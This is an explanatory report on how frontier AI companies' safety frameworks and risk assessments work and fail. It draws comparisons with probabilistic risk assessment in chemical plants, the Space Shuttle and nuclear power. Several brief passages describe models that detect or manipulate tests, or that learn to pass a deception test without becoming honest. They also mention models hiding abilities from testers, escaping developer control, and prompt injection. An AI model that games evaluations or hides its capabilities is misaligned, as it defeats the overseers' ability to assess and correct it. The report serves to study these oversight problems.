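# How Frontier AI Risk Assessments Fail in Practice Despite Sound Frameworks

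## Safety frameworks, risk assessments and how they are supposed to work

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. These risks include a model helping a novice build a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

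The frameworks differ in what they include. METR, the testing organisation that first proposed the idea, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for models in use. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or take some other decision. Eight name conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do during testing.

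Under a framework, staff carry out risk assessments, in which they identify hazards, estimate how likely and how harmful each is, and judge whether the risk is acceptable. The framework is a standing document, but each assessment covers particular models at a particular time, and its quality depends on who does it and how many weeks they have.

### One model through the chain

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the steps more fully than most. Imagine a company that applies something like it to a new system, Model A. (The test scores below are invented.)

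A risk assessment starts with a list of hazards, drawn up before Model A exists. Google's list has four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a joint domain for automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. For each domain, staff write scenarios and work out which abilities a model would need for them to happen. The smallest such set of abilities becomes the capability threshold. Google sets the cyberattack threshold at the ability to give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

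Nobody can tell from a test score alone whether a model has reached the actual threshold, so the company also sets an alert threshold, a warning level that a model is meant to reach first. Suppose the alert threshold for Model A is solving 50 of 100 simulated break-ins to computer networks. Testers give the model tools, computing time and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps), and it solves 58.

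Model A's score does not prove that it could do severe damage, because exercises are easier than defended networks, but a score of 40 would not have proved that it couldn't. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model. The company has also counted thresholds as crossed when it could not rule that out. In August 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments of a model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of its two threshold levels (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*,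 2025).

So the company treats Model A as over the threshold and adds safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harm. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can remove the refusals the developer trained in. Others govern use: training the model to refuse, automatic monitoring, identity checks and closing accounts. Developers layer these measures because each one sometimes fails. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt-injection attacks, which are inputs written to get round a model's safeguards, worked about half the time when attackers had ten tries.

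Staff next assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards are counted. Testers attack the safeguards, and staff consider the results along with how many people will have access and how often anyone has attempted this kind of misuse. Google also lets its staff consider other public models, reasoning that a release adds little risk if an equally capable and less guarded model is already available. Because Model A has reached a critical threshold, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

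Someone at the company then decides whether to release Model A. Google's document assigns this decision to "the appropriate governance function", while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they approve, the company releases the model with a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. Otherwise, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, with its argument for how much risk its models pose and why that risk is acceptable. After release, the company is supposed to monitor the model and reopen the assessment if the facts change.

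Each step relies on the results of the previous one without rechecking them. If nobody listed a hazard, it will have no threshold and no test, and the safety case can be flawless without addressing it.

### What the law now requires

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, and in California and the European Union they now have legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to write, publish and follow a framework, review it yearly, and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. When they release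 a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

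*Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2025) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and a company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. For the smallest company in scope, that maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, explains that the state's attorney general enforces the penalty.

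The California law largely leaves the content of a framework to the company. The company must describe its approach to thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and several other topics, but the law does not set the thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as deliberate: companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them choose their practices and collects evidence about the results. One side effect is that a company that promises less has fewer commitments to breach. Another is that a company's legally binding framework may not be its best-known one. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the law, while its better-known Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go further.

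New York and Illinois have enacted related laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. California may also adopt stricter rules, which so far are only recommendations. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes these recommendations of 18 November 2026, which would have the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown.

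The EU's AI Act has bound providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which is more specific than the California statute. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one above what the model has reached, a rule that METR quotes in full. As an example of this in practice, OpenAI's document calls for a written justification for accepting each model's risk, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also calls for a decision every six months on whether to update the report on the company's most capable models, and a yearly review of the framework.

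### Adding up the ways to fail

None of these duties tells a company how to estimate a risk. Other industries have methods for that, and the best known is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident scenarios, estimates the probability of each and sums them. It puts three questions to any system: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? If scenario *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of the accident is roughly

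P ≈ p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>

Adding the scenarios' probabilities gives the exact probability of an accident when no two scenarios can happen together, and a close enough estimate when all of them are rare. To compare accidents of different sizes, analysts multiply each scenario's probability by its harm before adding.

The probabilities often come from an event tree, which starts with one mishap and branches at every safeguard. For example, an industrial furnace's flame might go out about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year (all figures here are invented). If gas keeps flowing, it collects and explodes. A detector should sense the lost flame and signal an automatic valve to close. The detector fails 1 time in 100, and the valve sticks 1 time in 50. If gas still flows, an operator should close a hand valve, but does so too late 1 time in 10.

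| Detector | Automatic valve | Operator | Times per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | closes | not needed | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.09702 | safe |
| works | sticks | in time | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.001782 | safe |
| works | sticks | too late | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000198 | explosion |
| fails | no signal | in time | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0009 | safe |
| fails | no signal | too late | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | explosion |

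The two explosion rows add up to 0.000298 explosions a year, or one in about 3,400 years. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer puts the highest risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year. If the explosion would kill one person, the furnace's risk is about three times that limit.

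If the plant adds a second automatic valve that fails independently of the first, both stick 1 time in 2,500, and the total risk of an explosion drops to about 1 in 9,600 a year. This is the residual risk. The inherent risk is the risk with no safeguards, when every lost flame would end in an explosion, or 0.1 explosions a year. The tree also shows where to spend money next. A third valve would barely reduce the risk, because 96 percent of what remains comes from detector failures.

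It also shows how sensitive the answer is to a single assumption. The operator's 1 in 10 figure applies only if an alarm sounds, and the alarm may depend on the same detector. If an operator without an alarm is too late 8 times in 10, the residual risk rises to about 1 in 1,200.

### Where a chemical plant gets its scenarios

Chemical plants identify hazards such as a lost flame in advance through process hazard analysis, a structured review in which staff look for ways the process could cause an accident. US workplace-safety rules require this review where a plant holds large quantities of dangerous chemicals, and require an update at least every five years.

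In the most common version, a hazard and operability study, engineers and operators go through the plant's drawings one section of pipe or vessel at a time. They apply a fixed set of prompts ("no", "less", "more", "reverse") to properties such as flow, pressure and temperature. For "less flow" in the furnace's fuel line, they list a clogged filter as the cause. The consequence is that the flame dies, the flow recovers and gas fills the chamber. The existing safeguards are the detector, the valve and the operator. The team rates the likelihood and the harm, usually on a risk matrix, a grid that sorts each into broad bands such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. It then records an action, in this case adding the second valve, and who is responsible for it, before moving on to "more flow".

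The result is a long table, mostly in words. Its strength is that the prompts are tediously complete, so the team has to consider deviations that nobody was worried about. The team can then use PRA to quantify the worst rows.

### What carries over to AI

Spaceflight and chemicals are useful comparisons because both industries have used formal methods for decades and public inquiries have examined their accidents in detail. Trust in the numbers has not been steady. NASA's 2002 guide to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) recounts a legend that an early calculation gave the Apollo programme such a low chance of success that the agency gave up quantitative risk analysis until after it lost the Shuttle Challenger in 1986. Meanwhile, the nuclear industry developed the method. The guide also warns that chains of frequent, nearly harmless events are often more dangerous than the single rare disaster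 people tend to picture.

The comparison has serious limits. The most obvious is the lack of failure data. A refinery can look up how often valves stick, while AI companies, according to the engineer's essay for MIRI, "have benchmarks". Engineers can also split a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that a neural network does not divide into parts like that. The paper compares assessing one to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. It recommends estimating in bands, each a factor of ten wide, and writing down every assumption.

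AI models also change faster than industrial plants. A plant's hazard analysis may stand for five years, whereas Anthropic lets its risk reports stand for six months at most. Unlike a furnace, models may also increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, which is partly why Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its own standard on misalignment.

Error rates from other industries therefore do not transfer to AI. NASA's early Shuttle risk estimates were far too optimistic, but assessors cannot correct AI estimates by the same factor. Evidence from these industries is still useful for understanding how people under a deadline decide what to examine and how they respond to unwelcome results. Most of the differences make the AI assessor's job harder, so it would be odd to expect better results from AI companies than from industries with decades of data.

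AI companies have barely adopted the practice of publishing concrete estimates of residual risk. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like one. Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this by requiring each risk report to analyse the "leftover risk" for each threat, but it does not require a number.

### Bad rules, bad execution and honest error

When an assessment fails, the cause can lie in the framework, in the way staff applied it, or in neither.

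A company that follows a badly designed framework exactly will still get a bad answer. Five of the twelve policies in METR's comparison do not promise elicitation. A company with such a policy could comply with it while testing Model A without tools or scaffolding and recording 30 solved break-ins, even though a determined user would get 58. Outside reviewers have graded the frameworks poorly on points like this.

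Poor execution means that staff did not follow a sound rule. Anthropic (2026) keeps a list on its website, from October 2024, of ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, and it deserves credit for publishing the list. But it responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. That treats the lapse as a fault in the rule, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that was right.

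The hardest case is an assessment that staff carry out properly but that is still wrong. Model A might score 45, below the alert threshold, after an honest effort at elicitation, then score 70 four months after release because somebody has built better scaffolding. Or the hazard analysis could cover every pipe, and the furnace could still explode for a reason that none of the prompts covered. Stricter compliance would not have helped in either case, but wider safety margins or less confidence in the conclusion might have.

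Reliability engineers use the term "hidden failure" for a fault that normal operation does not reveal, such as a flat spare tyre. The essay for MIRI argues that AI developers can create such faults by accident. If they train a model until it passes a test for deception, the model may have become honest or just better at passing the test, and they cannot tell which from the score alone.

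## How sound the published frameworks are

A company must have a good rule before it can fail to carry it out. Outside reviewers doubt that most companies have such rules, though their judgments vary widely between parts of a framework.

The most detailed review is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. It uses 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score the same twelve frameworks that METR compared. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process.

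A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10 for barely acknowledging it, 25 for partly addressing it, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75, 90 or 100 for fuller treatment. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

For example, SaferAI grades companies on risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. It wants a tolerance to combine a harm with a probability, such as less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Meta scored 75 percent for describing the harm because it lists the specific catastrophes it wants to prevent. xAI scored 50 percent because it gives a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind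 scored 10 percent because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it. No company scored more than 10 percent for attaching a probability.

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI (33), the Emirati company G42 (24), Meta (21) and Google DeepMind (20). Cohere, which sells models to businesses, scored lowest with 8 percent. The median score of 18 percent lies between "barely acknowledged" and "partly addressed".

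| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best rules combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best rule that any of the twelve has on each criterion.

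Some individual rules scored well. Ten of the twelve companies got at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. OpenAI got 90 percent for its description of elicitation, and Anthropic got 100 percent for setting how often it tests. Amazon takes nearly three pages to describe how it protects model weights, and it names its encryption standards.

The frameworks scored lowest on what they leave out. No company scored above 10 percent for having a process to find kinds of risk not already on its list. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 percent. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them, and none promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

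### How much the ratings can bear

Anthropic's score of 34 percent rates its framework against an aspirational benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. It doesn't measure the share of risk that Anthropic controls. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable graders could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 percent, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI isn't meaningful.

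Two of their other caveats matter more here. The scores cover documents, and a company's practices can be better or worse than its document. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. A framework also earns points for having a rule, whether or not the rule is good, so a company that sets its capability thresholds far too high could still get full marks for having them.

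The graders also had a conflict of interest, which the study discloses. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. This affects more than G42's own score, because the 75 percent for combined governance rules depends partly on that framework. G42 got 90 percent for having a management risk committee, while no other company got more than 25, and it also had the top score for external audit.

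The percentages are also becoming outdated, since they cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published that same month, applies SaferAI's indicators to newer documents, but a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. The panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D.

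Those grades look higher than SaferAI's percentages, but the two scales can't be compared directly. Each panel member chose how much weight to give each indicator. Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese developer Z.ai each got a D- without having published any framework, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams. The panel's written comments are more useful than its letter grades. Like SaferAI, the panel complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative, that independent oversight is weak, and that companies have loosened earlier promises to pause.

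### What the standards have that the frameworks lack

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft with international standards such as ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices.

The frameworks are stronger than the general standards in some respects. They name specific dangers, set capability thresholds and specify what triggers a new round of tests. Some provide for reporting serious incidents, which the standards don't explicitly address, and for third-party testing, which the standards rarely mention.

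The frameworks tend to lack the reasoning that joins these parts together. They often don't define risk, explain why a threshold was set where it was, or translate a test result into a likelihood and a severity. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but risk also depends on how likely someone is to do harm with it and how bad the harm would be. Without a way to get from capability to risk, nobody can tell whether crossing a company's cyberattack threshold is about as dangerous as crossing its biological one. The standards also expect a company to set aside enough resources for risk management, but most of the frameworks are vague about this or don't mention it.

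Adopting the standards in full wouldn't fix the problem. Ziosi and colleagues describe them as often abstract, and the standards were not written with frontier AI in mind. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the current ISO 31000 dates from 2018. A company that followed ISO 31000 exactly would still have to work out how to test whether a model could help someone develop bioweapons.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Oxford group, sorts unsolved problems by cause, which helps to separate the gaps companies could close now from those they can't. In some cases, scientists haven't agreed on an answer. In others, AI practice conflicts with established risk management. In the rest, people agree on the right practice, but organisations apply it badly or not at all.

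SaferAI's findings fit this scheme fairly well. The thin safeguards against loss of control reflect missing science, since nobody has shown how to guarantee that a very capable model will stay under control. The conflict with established practice is clearest where companies judge their risk relative to their competitors. Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, but several frameworks let a company accept more risk if a rival already offers something similar. If every company does this, total risk can rise while each reports that it added little. Missing internal audits belong under poor implementation, because banks and nuclear operators have long used them. The fault there is in the framework, which doesn't require an audit, rather than in how staff follow it.

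These reviews agree partly because some of the same people contributed to them. SaferAI staff co-wrote both Oxford papers, and SaferAI supplied evidence for the Future of Life Institute's index. The next two objections come from other sources and go further.

### The chance of having missed something

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the frameworks are built around the wrong task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay as its authors' own view. They compare developing frontier AI to crossing a minefield, where you have to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for the ones you can't detect yet. They think the frameworks make a reasonable attempt at the first, do less about the second, and do almost nothing about the third.

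They want a framework to produce four estimates: the chance that the company failed to foresee a dangerous capability, the chance that its tests missed one, the chance that it can't provide adequate safeguards, and the residual risk. If the total is higher than the expected benefits justify, the company should stop.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the second estimate matters. Suppose staff think there is a 20 percent chance that Model A has some dangerous ability, and that their tests would miss it one time in four. The tests find nothing. If they never raise false alarms, the chance that Model A has the ability anyway is

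(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent. That might be acceptable for a minor harm and far too high for a pandemic. None of the five frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed had any provision for estimating such probabilities.

They also found that Anthropic's policy contradicted itself. It required a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments on the grounds that nobody understood it well enough yet. Poor understanding is a reason to give a wide estimate of the risk, and it doesn't show that the risk is small.

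Part of this objection is out of date, because the essay covers frameworks from early 2025 and an OpenAI framework from December 2023. Google's and Anthropic's current frameworks do call for an assessment of residual risk. OpenAI's framework has become weaker on unknown dangers. According to the essay, OpenAI promised in the 2023 framework to keep looking for new categories of catastrophic risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the later version.

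A guessed number can give false confidence, but Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess lets other people see the reasoning and challenge it. They expect honest numbers to look very bad because they think superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, but the objection doesn't depend on that belief. Some of the four estimates are harder to make than others. Nobody has a good method for estimating the probability of a danger that nobody has imagined. A miss rate is more practical to estimate, because a company could train a model to hide a known ability and count how often its testers fail to find it.

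### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, agree with the MIRI essay that a limit is missing, but disagree with it about almost everything else. They regard talk of existential risk as speculative and worry mainly about unreliable AI in military and other critical systems. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they object that AI companies choose their own risk tolerances. Publishing all four of the MIRI essay's estimates would not by itself meet this objection.

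They base the argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy experts should estimate a risk and the public, through its institutions, should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. Once society has set a limit, engineers can design to it. For instance, the strictest of the standard "safety integrity levels" allows a protective system to fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed.

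A safety case is the argument that a system meets a limit somebody has already set, so it comes last in this sequence. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework used safety cases to help set the limit. A developer that does this could choose a limit it already knows its system can meet.

SaferAI's scores support Khlaaf and Myers West on their main point, since almost every company got 0 percent for seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance. But companies can't fix this alone. California's law defines a catastrophe, but neither the law nor the companies' frameworks set an acceptable probability for one. Lawmakers could set that limit, but have so far left it to the companies. Khlaaf and Myers West also want evaluators to judge each use of a model separately, which makes sense for a targeting system but is much harder for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

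### "Early and meant to change"

The companies reply that their frameworks are first attempts at managing risks that mostly haven't appeared yet. Anthropic wrote that it expected to "continue refining" its framework as new risks emerged, and Meta said it hoped publishing its approach would encourage research into better ways to test models and quantify risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

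Frameworks have good reason to use flexible language. A company that fixed its test methods in 2023 would now be running obsolete tests, and SaferAI accepts that flexible language suits a document meant for internal learning. But it suits a legal commitment much less well, and frameworks now serve as both in California and the EU.

The frameworks are early, which explains why no company can say how to control a model much more capable than today's, but not why seven of the twelve had no internal audit. If the companies copied one another's best rules, the median score would triple without any new science. That estimate is probably somewhat high, since SaferAI had a part in G42's framework and smaller companies may promise more because they face less pressure to deliver.

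### Which parts are sound

Parts of the frameworks are sound on paper. The soundest is the commitment to test for listed dangers before release, with a serious effort at elicitation. The critics object to treating a clean result as proof of safety and to substituting tests for a full safety analysis, but not to testing itself. Written procedures for deciding on a release, reports of the results to senior leaders, protection of model weights and publication of test summaries are ordinary good practice in other industries. A company that promises these things and then skips, rushes or ignores them has failed in practice. But not every company has promised them, since five frameworks contain no commitment to elicitation.

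Crossing a capability threshold is a good reason to stop and think, but thresholds are not a sound measure of risk. Few companies have justified where they set them, and a model that stays below them could still be dangerous in ways the framework doesn't list.

The frameworks themselves are weak on risk tolerance, unknown dangers, loss of control, proof that safeguards are sufficient, and independent checks. When an assessment goes wrong in one of these areas, the staff may have done everything the framework required.

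## How far calculated risks have fallen short of real ones

AI companies publish so few numbers that nobody can check how accurate their risk estimates are. NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle are easier to check. Over thirty years, its staff and contractors repeatedly estimated the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. NASA lost two shuttles and their crews, and near the end of the programme it worked out what the risk had probably been from the start.

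### One spacecraft, many estimates

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke up during launch in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Columbia broke up on its return in 2003 because foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett collected the main estimates of the chance of losing the crew on a single flight. The table below lists these estimates, along with what NASA's managers and engineers believed the chance was at the time of the Challenger accident.

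| Date | Source of the estimate | Method | Chance per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Company | engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax, SERA Inc. | failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1986 | NASA managers | unclear | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1986 | working engineers | judgment | about 1 in 100 |
| 1995 | NASA | PRA of some systems and flight phases | 1 in 131 |
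| 1998 | unpublished analysis | similar, without integrating the parts | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | NASA | full-scope PRA | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| 2011 | NASA, looking back at the first flight | full-scope PRA | about 1 in 12 |

NASA kept changing the vehicle, so the risk could have been 1 in 12 in 1981 and 1 in 90 in 2010. The fair comparison for the 1 in 12 figure is with the estimates from the 1980s.

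The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared two estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one launch. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000 and engineers at 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

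It is hard to tell what the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 referred to. Feynman gives it both for the loss of the whole vehicle and for the main engines alone. (Engineers at the NASA centre responsible for the engines put their risk at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100.) Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, attributes the same figure to an internal NASA analysis of booster failure. It can't be right for all three, because if the engines and the boosters would each destroy the vehicle once in 100,000 flights, the total risk would already be 1 in 50,000 without counting any other cause. The managers seem to have used the number to mean "very safe" rather than to have calculated it.

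NASA needed an estimate of the Shuttle's risk because the Shuttle was due to carry a space probe with plutonium on board. According to Jones, the first study identified the boosters as the greatest danger and put their historical failure rate at about 1 in 40. NASA then "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers complained that the analysts had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, apparently because the sponsor told them to.

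NASA officials defended the low risk figures by arguing that the old records covered uncrewed rockets. They wrote in 1985 that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

So we can learn little about the limits of risk analysis from the worst of these estimates. Weatherwax, who made more use of the failure data, produced an estimate within a factor of three of NASA's later figure for the first flight.

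### How NASA arrived at 1 in 12

Teri Hamlin of NASA's Johnson Space Center led the retrospective, described in *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011). Hamlin started with the then-current Shuttle probabilistic risk assessment, which drew on thirty years of flights and two accident investigations. Hamlin then applied it to important earlier flights, beginning with the first, modeling each vehicle as NASA had flown it.

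The calculated risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main sources. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger then cut it by about 40 percent, a change in how NASA applied the tank's foam raised it by about 80 percent, and the repairs after Columbia cut it by about 35 percent. Orr (2015) notes in an analysis of Shuttle software errors that NASA put the chance of a fatal software error during the first launch at 1 in 600, which is higher than the 1982 estimate for losing the vehicle from any cause.

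But 1 in 12 comes from a model, and other versions of the model gave other numbers. Early in 2011, *Florida Today* reported 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen (Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*). The flight record can't show which figure is right. If each of the first 25 flights had a 1 in 12 chance of disaster, NASA should have expected to lose about two vehicles, and it lost one. The chance of losing one or none would have been 37 percent, so the record is consistent with a risk of 1 in 12, but it fits a somewhat lower risk at least as well.

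The flight record is much stronger evidence against the managers' estimate than against the engineers'. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing any vehicle in 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 22 percent.

NASA could have seen at the time that 1 in 100,000 was wrong, because its own engineers and at least one consultant had already given estimates a thousand or more times higher. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, told *Florida Today* that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, but that is true only of the exact figure.

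### The part a good calculation would have missed

Suppose NASA had used all its data and done a thorough PRA in the 1980s. Benjamin and colleagues tried to work out how far off it would still have been. They define a ratio, written here as K:

K = total risk / known risk

Known risk is what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would have calculated at the time. Total risk also includes unknown and underappreciated risks, which are scenarios the analysts would have left out or given too low a probability. K is total risk divided by known risk, so it equals 1 when the calculation is right, and a K of 5 means the calculation misses four-fifths of the real risk.

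One of the three found the known risk by removing from the retrospective what NASA had learned from the accidents. He replaced the high early probabilities for booster failure and debris strikes with the much lower values that NASA assigned decades later. That reduced the calculated risk of the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42, so K was about 3.5. K was about 5 just before Challenger's last flight and about 3 before the 87th flight.

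The Challenger and Columbia accidents both came from underappreciated risks. Before Challenger, engineers knew the booster seals could fail in the cold, and before Columbia they knew foam could hit the orbiter. The shuttle had flown safely with both problems, which made them overconfident. The models of foam damage also lacked proper validation across the full range of flight conditions.

Nobody in the 1980s made the estimate in the denominator, which is the weak point in this calculation. Values from after the redesigns may be lower than a careful analyst would have chosen in 1981, which would make K too high. Weatherwax's 1 in 35 is somewhat reassuring because it is close to the reconstructed 1 in 42, but he used a different method and the match may be luck.

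Even so, K helps to separate two kinds of error. A competent calculation would probably have been too low by a factor of three to five, while the managers' figure was too low by a factor of more than 8,000. Better methods could have corrected most of the managers' error, but only if the managers had been willing to accept the result.

### Rockets and reactors

Other rockets show a similar pattern, although most of them never had a PRA. Benjamin and colleagues looked at nineteen launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among systems with at least five launches, 28 percent of their first five launches failed, compared with about 7 percent of all launches.

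Three families of rocket had enough data to estimate K. The estimates use one curve for the steep early fall in failures and another for the slow decline in known risk, and K is the ratio of their starting values. For the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers built in a great hurry during the Cold War, the curves start at failure probabilities of 0.72 and 0.073, so K was about 10. K was about 3 for the American Atlas and about 1 for Delta, whose designers started from an older rocket and replaced its unreliable parts.

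In each programme, the total risk halved roughly every 40 flights, because engineers fixed the cause of each failure they saw. The ratios are less certain than the trend, because Benjamin and colleagues estimated the early failure rate from the number of launches it took to reach ten failures, and they acknowledge that other methods give quite different results, both higher and lower. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, NASA risk analysts Cross and Vesely likewise write that new rockets have failed far more often in early flights than PRA predicted, because analysts typically model a mature vehicle whose early faults are already gone.

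Nuclear power allows a more direct check, because analysts had predicted how often reactor cores would melt. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full modern PRA, put the chance at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the rate was nearer ten times the prediction at first, since two of the accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years.

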